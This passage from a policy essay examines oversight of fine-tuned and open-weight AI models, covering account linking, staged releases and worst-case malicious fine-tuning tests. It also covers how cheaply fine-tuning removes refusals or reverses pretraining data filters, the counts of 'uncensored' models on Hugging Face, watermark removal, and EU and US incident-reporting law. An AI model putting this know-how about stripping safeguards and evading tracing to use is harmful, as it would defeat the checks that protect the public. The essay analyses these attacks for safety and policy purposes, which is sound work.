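| Links three accounts in use at the same time, and bans all of them if it catches one | 8% |

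In the second row, the provider can catch each later attempt by recognising the person or by detecting the misuse afresh, so the probability of catching it rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.562, or about 0.91. Even with perfect recognition, the person has a 44% chance of success, because the first attempt may succeed before the provider has identified them as a misuser. When someone runs three accounts at once, good linking makes the extra accounts a disadvantage, because all three have to escape detection and the chance of that is only 0.438³, or about 8%.

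Anthropic follows this reasoning when it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. A provider of hosted fine-tuning can also check training files, because a banned customer who wants the same model back will probably upload much the same file. If the provider has kept a fingerprint of the old file, it can check new uploads against it before training starts. An attacker can rewrite the examples, but that takes work and may make the tuned model less effective.

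Linking accounts can also go wrong, because two honest customers may use the same public dataset, or one of them may connect through the same private network service as a criminal. The provider should therefore examine a new account more closely when it matches, and ban it only if its conduct or other evidence supports the connection.

Providers that share what they know can make it harder for a banned customer to start again at another company. OpenAI could connect the influence operation that Anthropic had found to its own earlier case because Anthropic had published a detailed report. The operators who ran DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines had no account that a provider could ban.

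## Oversight after the weights have been handed over

Most of the earlier checks depend on the provider's own servers. Once a fine-tuner has downloaded the weights, the provider cannot see how the model is trained or used, and it cannot withdraw the copy.

Installing fixes also becomes voluntary. A provider can fix a flaw in a hosted model for every customer at once, but a flaw in an open-weight model stays in each downloaded copy until its owner installs a new version, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in how people judge their risk.

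Tse and colleagues think the largest open models are most dangerous in the hands of well-resourced groups, because running and tuning them takes expertise and a lot of computing power. But if just one such group strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result, anyone who downloads that version gets an unsafe model without any fine-tuning.

Before releasing the weights, the provider can test the model and build in safeguards that are hard to remove. After that, it relies on its licence and on the websites that distribute copies.

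### The case for releasing weights anyway

The provider's inability to see what fine-tuners do with the weights also protects the fine-tuners' privacy. A hospital can tune an open model on patient records and run it in its own building without showing the records to another company. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of a government running OpenAI's open models on classified networks that have no outside connection.

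Nobody can withdraw an open model from an honest user either. A company that has tuned one can keep using it indefinitely, whereas OpenAI's customers will lose their tuned versions of GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

Open weights also let outsiders check developers' claims by examining a model's internal activity, repeating published experiments and attacking the model with the tools a criminal would use. Much of the research on fine-tuning depended on this access, and Fraser, Plaut and Youstra all worked with open models. However, finding a flaw does not repair the copies already in use, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

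*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open models, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. This argument is persuasive when similar models are already public, since withholding one more would prevent little. It is much weaker for a model that can do something dangerous that no public model can, because people who wanted that ability could not get it elsewhere. A provider therefore needs to know how much dangerous ability its model would add to what is already available, including after someone has fine-tuned it for harm.

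### Testing a deliberately harmful version

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often the released version refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI object that a determined attacker will modify the model. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, they made harmful versions of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and measured what those versions could do. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

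The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI's safety training therefore offered little protection against an attacker who could fine-tune the model this way, and the risk depended on what the model could do once it complied.

They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on specialist problems and gave it a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

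OpenAI compared the results with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. The harmful version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, with browsing. It still fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

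The hacking version hardly improved. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated attacks on a whole network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Repeated attempts would help an attacker, but the researchers estimated that a 75% success rate on the professional challenges would take 367 tries. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

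OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached the High level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The tests contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

The study could have underestimated the danger. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the biology material that OpenAI had removed from the model's original training. The comparison with other open models is biased in the opposite direction. The researchers did not tune those models for harm, so some of gpt-oss's small lead in biology may come from its extra training. OpenAI also set the risk level, ran most of the tests and made the decision, although SecureBio's results agree with its own. The conclusion holds only for a model about as capable as gpt-oss was in 2025.

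Comparing each model with its predecessors can also let risk build up. If every new release is allowed to score three points above the best open model already available, ten releases in a row could raise the score by 30 points, even though none adds much by itself. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Such tests seem to be rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that, to its authors' knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model for which a developer has reported them. The tests show what a future modification could do, but they can't detect one that someone makes after release. They prevent harm only if the developer responds to a bad result by withholding or changing the model.

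A developer that is unsure can release the model in stages. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights last. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also favours staged releases. During the early stages, the developer can still vet and monitor users and change its mind, and defenders have time to prepare.

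### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Refusal training teaches a model not to use some of what it knows, but fine-tuning can quickly undo this. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning such knowledge by filtering the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. Software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8.4% of those in the main phase of training. A looser one passed some of them to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering.

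To measure the effect, the researchers asked the models questions on subjects close to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right on the standard multiple-choice test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no clear decline.

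The researchers report that the filtered models were also more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. They tuned the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, in 10,000 training steps. Tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it rapidly undid the leading alternative. An honest fine-tuner is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident. The developer of the school app could still weaken the model's refusals, because filtering removes only knowledge.

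Partial filtering of pretraining data may achieve little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when pretraining gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

A model whose training data was well filtered can still use dangerous information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of such material, helped prevent this. Every combination of safeguards they tested failed when an attacker both supplied the information and fine-tuned the model.

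The resistance also looks less impressive in dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing O'Brien's filter would take less than $100 of computing. This assumes the attacker has suitable text and knows how to tune a model, and either could be a real obstacle. The filtering run took about 2,900 hours of processor time, or roughly $11,500 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues use for the same type of processor.

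They tested the idea on protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of text. Leaving virus proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, but had little effect on their predictions for other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the models' performance, at a cost of no more than about $80 even for the largest model.

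In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering. At intervals throughout pretraining, they trained models to do badly on the unwanted subject, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

| Study | What the researchers tried to keep out | Largest model | What it took to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion weights | Up to 305 million tokens, or under $100 by the later estimate |
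| Maiwald and colleagues | Virus proteins | 3 billion | $47 to $79 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical knowledge | 1 billion | Over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone |

If the factor of 20 also applied to O'Brien's model, which nobody has shown, the cost of reversal would rise from $100 to about $2,000. That might deter a curious teenager but not a group planning an attack. Model size could matter more. In the protein study, restoring a model 20 times larger took roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing. The largest open-weight models are far bigger than any in the table, so reversing a filter on one of them may be expensive, but these experiments cannot show how expensive.

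Developers' claims about durable safeguards also need outside testing. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks for this purpose. It reports that developers often claim their published defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but in independent tests the best have lasted several hundred. Those figures come mostly from safeguards added after pretraining, which have a worse record than filtering.

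Another method concentrates dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model during pretraining, so the developer can remove that part before release and keep the full version for trusted users. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

Durable safeguards come closest to prevention of all the measures that still work after release, because they make dangerous modifications harder wherever someone attempts them. They do not detect or record attempts, and they do not stop a fraudster from writing fake bank letters, which requires no knowledge that a developer could reasonably leave out of the model.

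### What licences forbid, and who enforces them

A licence sets out what people may do with the weights, and many licences set few limits. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) reports that 61.5% of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, have an ordinary open-source licence, while 12.1% have a licence that restricts how people use them. Well-known models with use restrictions include Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which have similar rules on defamation and harassment. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence.

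The licences differ more on removing safeguards. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) describes making versions of several open models that no longer refuse requests. It concludes that Apache 2.0 allows sharing these versions and that Mistral's research licence allows it for research. It withholds its versions of Gemma 2 because Google's policy for that model forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". Someone else had already put a version of Gemma 2 without refusals on Hugging Face despite this policy.

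Ending a licence removes the legal permission to use a model, but the user still has the file. Meta's Llama 2 licence of 2023, for example, ended if the user trained another model with Llama or brought a copyright claim against Meta over it. A company with lawyers and a reputation would take termination seriously, but an anonymous user can keep using the model. Even if a licence requires deletion, the provider cannot check that it happened. Policy updates are also hard to enforce. Thinking Machines Lab treats continued use as acceptance of a revised policy, but someone running the model offline may never see the revision.

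Restrictions also get lost as models pass from one person to another. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In 35.5% of cases where a model went into an application, the application's licence dropped the model's restrictive clauses. A developer who reads only the last licence in the chain may break the original one without knowing it. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found a similar problem further upstream. In 91,067 of the 232,270 supply chains it examined (about 39%), a product had a definite licence label even though the licence of something it was built from was unknown.

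This kind of mistake is fairly easy to fix. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype tool that can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications, and sharing sites could show the original terms automatically. Neither measure would affect someone who deliberately ignores the terms.

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that in 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and that its staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's licence. The case shows that a licence can give a site grounds to act. But the models were on public display, the site removed them rather than the developer, and the dispute was about a politician, not weakened safeguards.

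A licence deters people who have something to lose from making unsafe modifications, and it gives the provider a legal claim if someone else discovers one. On its own, it gives the provider no way to detect or prevent such modifications.

### Counting and removing unsafe versions

When people publish their tuned models, the sites that host them can see activity that the provider cannot. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. It counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, which are smaller files that run more easily on ordinary computers, from January 2024 to early March 2026. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in late 2025.

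These counts are rough. 10a Labs had GPT-5 classify the search results and did not check its decisions against human judgements. Because 10a Labs counted pages on the site, the same weights may appear more than once, and models that people kept private or shared elsewhere are missing. Earlier studies that 10a Labs cites used other methods and found 8,608 and about 11,000 models. One of those studies found that the models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so a model that its maker calls "uncensored" may still refuse about a quarter of them.

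A lack of safeguards does not prove that a model serves a harmful purpose. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards, and its classifier judged 25% to be explicitly malicious. The others included general chatbots, security tools and document-processing software, which could have legitimate or harmful uses. The applications' descriptions revealed more about intent than the models' own pages, so a site looking for misuse should probably start with those descriptions.

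Removing a model works poorly once copies exist. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, which suggests that a site could reduce the supply by acting against very few people. The second-largest account, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected the data. According to 10a Labs, further copies remain in circulation, though it gives no number. Much of this copying is semi-automated, so another account could continue it. Removal still makes a model harder to find, which may stop casual users, but it does not affect files that people have already downloaded.

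Sites that distribute models can also control downloads. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to shift to these sites, because users no longer access the model through its developer. The effect depends on how strict the checks are. The researchers who removed refusals from open models put five of their versions behind an access request that Hugging Face approves automatically, which records the requesting account but turns nobody away.

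A more ambitious site could test uploaded models as a hosted provider does, since it holds the weights. The simpler audits by Egler and colleagues cost about $1 each, so auditing the 1.6 million models in Jewitt's study would cost at least $1.6 million, not counting the much larger expense of running the models. The site would also usually lack the training data, which helped those auditors most. Testing only models that many people download would make more sense. Such tests would detect unsafe modifications, including accidental ones, and the site could prevent some harm by acting before a model spreads.

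### Tracing a tuned model to its origin

If a tuned model causes harm, investigators may want to know which model it came from. The easiest place to look is the uploader's description. 10a Labs could not establish the origin of the base model for 777 of 12,360 Hugging Face entries (6.3%). Most of these were repackaged models with invented names. The origins given for the other entries may still be wrong, because an uploader may have named the wrong model by mistake or on purpose.

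Technical methods can help trace a model's origin without relying on the uploader's honesty. An investigator who has the weights can compare them with those of known models and infer which one they descend from. A developer can also hide a mark in the weights before release, or add a fingerprint, such as an unusual reply that the model gives only to a secret prompt. This kind of fingerprint can work even if the investigator can only send prompts to the model. Text watermarks, which are patterns of word choice that software can recognise, may help identify a model from its output alone.

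Someone who controls a model's weights can remove a watermark by training or editing them. Tse and colleagues say that, with some effort, people can defeat both weight watermarks and methods that infer a model's ancestry, but that these methods still make anonymous misuse harder. A missing watermark proves little about a model's origin, because criminals have a reason to remove it, even though honest companies don't.

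A successful trace also identifies a model, not a person. If investigators establish that the fraudster's letters came from a version of Llama, the suspect could be anyone who downloaded Llama or a copy of it. Tracing shows where a modified model came from, usually after someone has found it by other means.

A reliable record of which models derive from which may be more useful for fixing flaws. When researchers discover a flaw in a widely used open model, the record would let a model-sharing site warn the people who maintain models derived from it. Most of those people are not hiding anything, so they have no reason to remove the marks that make the record possible.

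## What the law requires providers and fine-tuners to disclose

A law can require model providers and fine-tuners to disclose information that neither would volunteer to disclose in a contract or licence. It can require them to send that information to a regulator as well as to each other.

| Who informs whom | What they could disclose | Harm this can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider to fine-tuner** | Abilities, known weaknesses, how much tuning the safeguards can withstand | Accidents by honest fine-tuners |
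| **Fine-tuner to provider** | Changes to the model, new purposes, incidents | Repeated accidents, and flaws that affect many tuned models |
| **Provider to regulator** | Test results, serious incidents | Neglect by the provider, and dangers that several companies each see in part |
| **Fine-tuner to regulator** | What it changed, harm caused by its product | Harm from models that the provider cannot see |

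Documentation helps people who are trying to be careful, such as the developer of the school app. A fraudster would ignore it and would not file truthful reports.

### What fine-tuners in the EU are entitled to know

The EU's AI Act uses "provider" more broadly than the AI industry often does. The term covers companies that sell finished AI systems as well as those that develop models, so a fine-tuner with its own app can be a provider too. Below, "provider" still means the developer of the original model.

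Article 53 of the Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under a rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

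Providers of these models must give documentation to companies that build AI systems on them, without waiting to be asked. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, inputs and outputs, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data.

Very little of this would help someone fine-tune a model safely. The list does not include how quickly fine-tuning weakens the safeguards, which kinds of data damage them, or how to retest them afterwards. Providers must give the documentation to companies that plan to put the model into an AI system, so someone who only tunes a model and publishes the weights may have no right to it.

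Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for access. A licence that allows only research or requires large companies to seek separate permission does not count as open source. The European Commission does allow exempt providers to place proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses.

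### Fine-tuning for a high-risk use

Fine-tuners have stronger rights when they turn a general system into one the Act classes as high-risk, for example by tuning it to rank job applicants. The fine-tuner then takes on the legal duties for that system. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the company that first supplied the system must cooperate and, where relevant, provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the fine-tuner access for testing.

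A careful fine-tuner needs these things, but the supplier can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. It has another reason to do so, because draft guidance reported in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) would treat a broadly applicable system as high-risk unless its supplier excludes high-risk uses. One sentence in the instructions could therefore exempt the supplier from both the high-risk rules and the duty to help. A fine-tuner who ignored that sentence would have to meet all the requirements without the supplier's help, which would also be bad for the job applicants.

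A separate rule requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, including models. The agreement must specify what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their weights are public.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the Act leaves the content of these agreements largely open. He sees some value in the flexibility, but worries that suppliers who fear excessive demands will keep their models out of high-risk uses, including medical ones. He recommends guidance based on principles and worked examples. The paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies with an interest in how far these duties go, including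 Apple and Microsoft, but Schnurr alone is responsible for its conclusions.

Cloud hosting makes the agreement harder to use. Schnurr notes that a customer who tunes a model through a cloud host has a contract with the host, but perhaps not with the model's developer. The host can describe its own service, but it may not know how the developer trained the safeguards or where they fail. The customer needs the host to get that information, but the host's contract with the developer may not provide for it.

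None of this will help for some time. According to Mayer Brown, the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education until 2 December 2027, and the rules for safety components in regulated products until 2 August 2028.

### When a fine-tuner takes on a provider's duties

A fine-tuner can change a model so much that EU law treats the result as a new one. In the European Commission's view, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

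For many large language models, training compute in FLOP is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens processed in training. An open-weight model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have taken about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion). The threshold for a modification is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Fine-tuning job on this model | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
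|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples of 500 tokens each, five epochs | 250,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.000005% |
| A company's records, 10 million tokens, three epochs | 30 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0006% |
| As much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filter | 305 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.006% |
| The smallest job that reaches the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

Tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so a fine-tuner reaches the threshold only by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer. The job in the first row uses a twenty-millionth of the compute needed to reach the threshold, but it could be enough to strip a model's safeguards.

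The threshold is also a poor guide to gains in ability. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others on techniques for improving a model after its main training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The European Commission defends its approach by saying that compute is fairly easy to estimate and that a relative threshold treats large and small models alike. It acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold today and says the rule is mainly forward-looking. It also reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a change large enough to reach the threshold will affect systemic risk. That implies the provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, which include nearly all fine-tuning. For the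 most advanced models, the rule therefore seems to leave much of the responsibility for ordinary fine-tuning with the original provider.

It is not entirely clear how strictly the threshold applies. In the guidelines it is only an indicator of a significant change, so a regulator could argue that fine-tuning below the threshold has significantly changed the model's systemic risk if it removes every safeguard. The European Commission's FAQ is stricter and says that fine-tuners become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. Neither document is binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling.

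A fine-tuner may not know how much compute the original training took. Providers include computing resources in their documentation for authorities, but the FAQ does not list them among the information for companies that build on the model. If the fine-tuner cannot reasonably know or estimate the figure, the European Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For the 70-billion-weight model, the threshold would fall from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which a fine-tuner would reach after about 79 billion tokens. A provider that discloses its training compute can therefore spare its largest customers duties they would otherwise have.

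A fine-tuner who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification, and the required copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the data used in it. If the original model posed systemic risk, the fine-tuner must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the modified model's risks.

With hosted fine-tuning, it may be unclear who modified the model. The European Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding this when customers tune a model through an API. By that reasoning, OpenAI could count as the modifier of a model that a customer tuned on OpenAI's servers. Schnurr, however, thinks the customer may become the provider of a model tuned on a cloud service. Holding the company with the weights responsible makes sense because only it can retest the model and switch it off, but the customer knows more about why it chose the data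 and how it will use the model.

### Reporting serious incidents

Providers of models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission counts serious security breaches, such as theft of the weights, as serious incidents. It also counts incidents that lead directly or indirectly to death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

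The reporting duty covers harm that has already happened. A provider that finds a tuned model giving out weapons instructions, and blocks the model before anyone uses them, may not have to report it. Knowing about the near miss could still help other providers, particularly if an ordinary dataset caused it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds deadlines for first reports from companies that sign it: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The Code also asks signatories to leave a safety margin in their risk assessments, because a model may become more capable or lose its safeguards after they test it.

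Signatories must also make it easier for companies that modify their models to report incidents, either to the signatory or to the authorities, but this does not oblige those companies to report. Articles 25, 53 and 55 do not require an ordinary fine-tuner to tell the provider about a change or an incident. The flow of information from fine-tuner to provider is the weakest of the four, as it was in the agreements that companies wrote for themselves. A fine-tuner that turns its model into a high-risk system will have to report incidents to national authorities once those rules apply, but the provider may not be told.

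Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office if they think its provider has broken the law. A fine-tuner who receives poor documentation could use this right, although a small company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", so it will probably question a provider with poor documentation before fining it.

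Providers that have not signed the Code may get more of those questions, including detailed ones about changes to a model throughout its life. This gives them a reason to keep records of how their models are modified. The Commission will also consider reducing fines for providers that keep the Code's commitments.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. This deadline applies to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which came out before August 2025. Many of OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers will lose their tuned models in January 2027, months before the law requires full documentation for the original models.

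### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total, but the developer must itself have used that much compute. A business that fine-tunes someone else's model is therefore very unlikely to be covered, even if the resulting model is dangerous.

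Covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include unauthorised access or changes to a model's weights that result in death or injury. A fine-tuner who changes a model with permission and accidentally injures someone does not clearly fit that description, though harm on a catastrophic scale would count anyway. Members of the public may also report incidents, so a fine-tuner can report one voluntarily.

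New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on the developers of the largest models, who must report a safety incident within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it requires little disclosure from ordinary fine-tuners.

### Who should have the duty?

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with the gap. Lawmakers could place duties on providers, place them directly on fine-tuners, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people can sue for harm caused by carelessness. The researchers favour starting with guidance and duties on providers, then adding duties for a small group of fine-tuners if those measures prove insufficient.

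The law could require providers to test how a model might become more dangerous after tuning, monitor modifications, and cut off access when they find a prohibited one. It could also require them to vet fine-tuners, restrict large modifications, and leave a "buffer" in their safety assessments. For example, a provider that allows fine-tuning might have to show that the model would stay safe even if tuning made it somewhat more capable. These rules would build on work that many providers say they already do, and regulators would have to supervise only a few large companies.

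Williams and colleagues accept much of the reasoning behind several objections to this approach. A provider that is liable for its customers' changes may ban fine-tuning or store everyone's conversations for longer than necessary. Providers cannot predict every modification, and many of the duties would be impractical for open weights. A company might also avoid a ban on certain training data by setting up a subsidiary to do the tuning. Williams and colleagues would address this last problem by holding whoever has economic control of the work responsible. For the others, they suggest letting the required measures vary with how the provider releases the model.

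If fine-tuners had legal duties, a regulator could act directly against someone who had made a model dangerous, and honest companies would know what the law expects of them. But a regulator could hardly inspect every fine-tuner. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Start-ups may also find the paperwork much harder to afford than large companies would, and fine-tuners may lack the access they need to find and fix a problem.

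To limit the burden, Williams and colleagues sketch a test for the riskiest cases. It would apply only if the original model was already regulated. The fine-tuner would then have duties if it had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had another reason to believe that its changes could have created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the provider, a marked increase in dangerous abilities, or heavy use of compute. They suggest setting the compute threshold very high at first, perhaps at 10% of the level that brings an original model under regulation.

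A fine-tuner that met the test would have to register with the authority and describe the modification and the intended use. It would also have to show either that the change did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that new safeguards had dealt with the risk. Similarly, a company that wants to modify a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate showing that the whole aircraft remains safe.

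This test seems better than the EU's compute threshold because it would cover someone who deliberately removed safeguards with a hundred examples. It would still miss the school app, whose developer did not know that anything had changed. The researchers' proposal would protect that developer mainly through voluntary guidance encouraging providers to tell fine-tuners when a modification appears to have increased risk. There is a good case for making this a legal duty when the provider has already tested the tuned model, because sending the result to the customer would take almost no effort.

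Tort law can deal with harms that no lawmaker foresaw, and it does not burden people who cause none. But it helps only after the harm has occurred, and a victim may struggle to find out who modified the model and whether that person was careless. The contract between provider and fine-tuner may also shift the cost from one to the other. Disclosure rules would make tort claims easier to bring. Williams and colleagues point to EU food law, under which businesses must be able to identify whom they bought from and sold to. Similar records for tuned models would help a victim trace the model back to its provider, at least when the fine-tuners in between were honest.

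### When too many reports hide the serious ones

If the penalty for failing to report is too high, reports become less useful. The economist Előd Takáts showed why in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), which models how banks report suspected money laundering. In the model, a bank judges how suspicious each transaction is but cannot pass everything it knows to the government. It can report the transaction, and the government decides which reports to investigate. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, so a higher fine leads it to also report transactions it finds less suspicious. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports nearly everything, and its reports no longer help the government tell suspicious transactions from ordinary ones.

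The same can happen with AI incidents. Suppose a provider notices 10,000 unusual events in a year. Twenty of them each have a 50% chance of being serious, and the other 9,980 each have a 0.1% chance, so each group contains about ten serious incidents. A report costs €5,000 to prepare, and the authority eventually discovers every serious incident that the provider failed to report. Reporting an event saves the provider money when the event's chance of being serious exceeds the cost of the report divided by the fine.

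| Fine for silence | Provider reports if the chance exceeds | Reports | Serious incidents among them | Found if the authority can investigate 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | 5% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| €15 million | 0.033% | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2 on average |

With the higher fine, the provider reports every serious incident, but the authority finds almost none of them because it has to choose 100 reports at random. With the lower fine, the provider reports only half of the serious incidents, but the authority finds all of those. A much lower fine would not help, because below €10,000 the provider would save money by reporting nothing.

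Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, and considers the US evidence on bank reporting consistent with his model. A fee seems a bad idea for fine-tuners, since it would discourage honest ones from admitting accidents. Requiring a short explanation of what happened would also make careless reporting harder, and would give the authority information it could use.

Providers may be able to avoid part of the problem by sending the logs, the test results and an estimate of the event's seriousness with each report. The authority can then start with the most serious events. This works only if the estimates are honest, and a provider that expects a heavy fine for underestimating an incident has a reason to rate every incident as serious.

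The threshold for an urgent report should therefore depend on facts a company can check, such as an injury, a theft of weights or a large financial loss. If the rule covered anything that "might indicate a risk", every flag from an automated audit could become a report. In the earlier example of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, that would mean 128 reports, about 100 of them for harmless jobs. Near misses could go into a quarterly summary that gives the number of tuned models that failed a safety test, the kind of data involved and how the fine-tuner responded. Penalties should be much higher for hiding an injury than for misjudging a borderline case.

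Fine-tuners need a similarly narrow rule, even though most would rarely have anything to report. If each of the 18,000 organisations using Microsoft's service in late 2023 sent one precautionary report a year, Microsoft would receive about 49 a day. The rule could require a fine-tuner to tell its provider promptly if the tuned model contributed to serious harm or failed a safety test that the original had passed. Under the second condition, the school app's developer would have to report the problem before anyone was hurt, provided somebody had given the developer a test to run.

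## What oversight costs the fine-tuner

Most forms of oversight require a fine-tuner to show its data to another company, wait for that company's decision, or both. The fine-tuner may have to expose confidential records, and it becomes dependent on a provider that knows a lot about its business. It may also decide against some harmless projects to avoid the exposure and delay.

### Confidential data and zero retention

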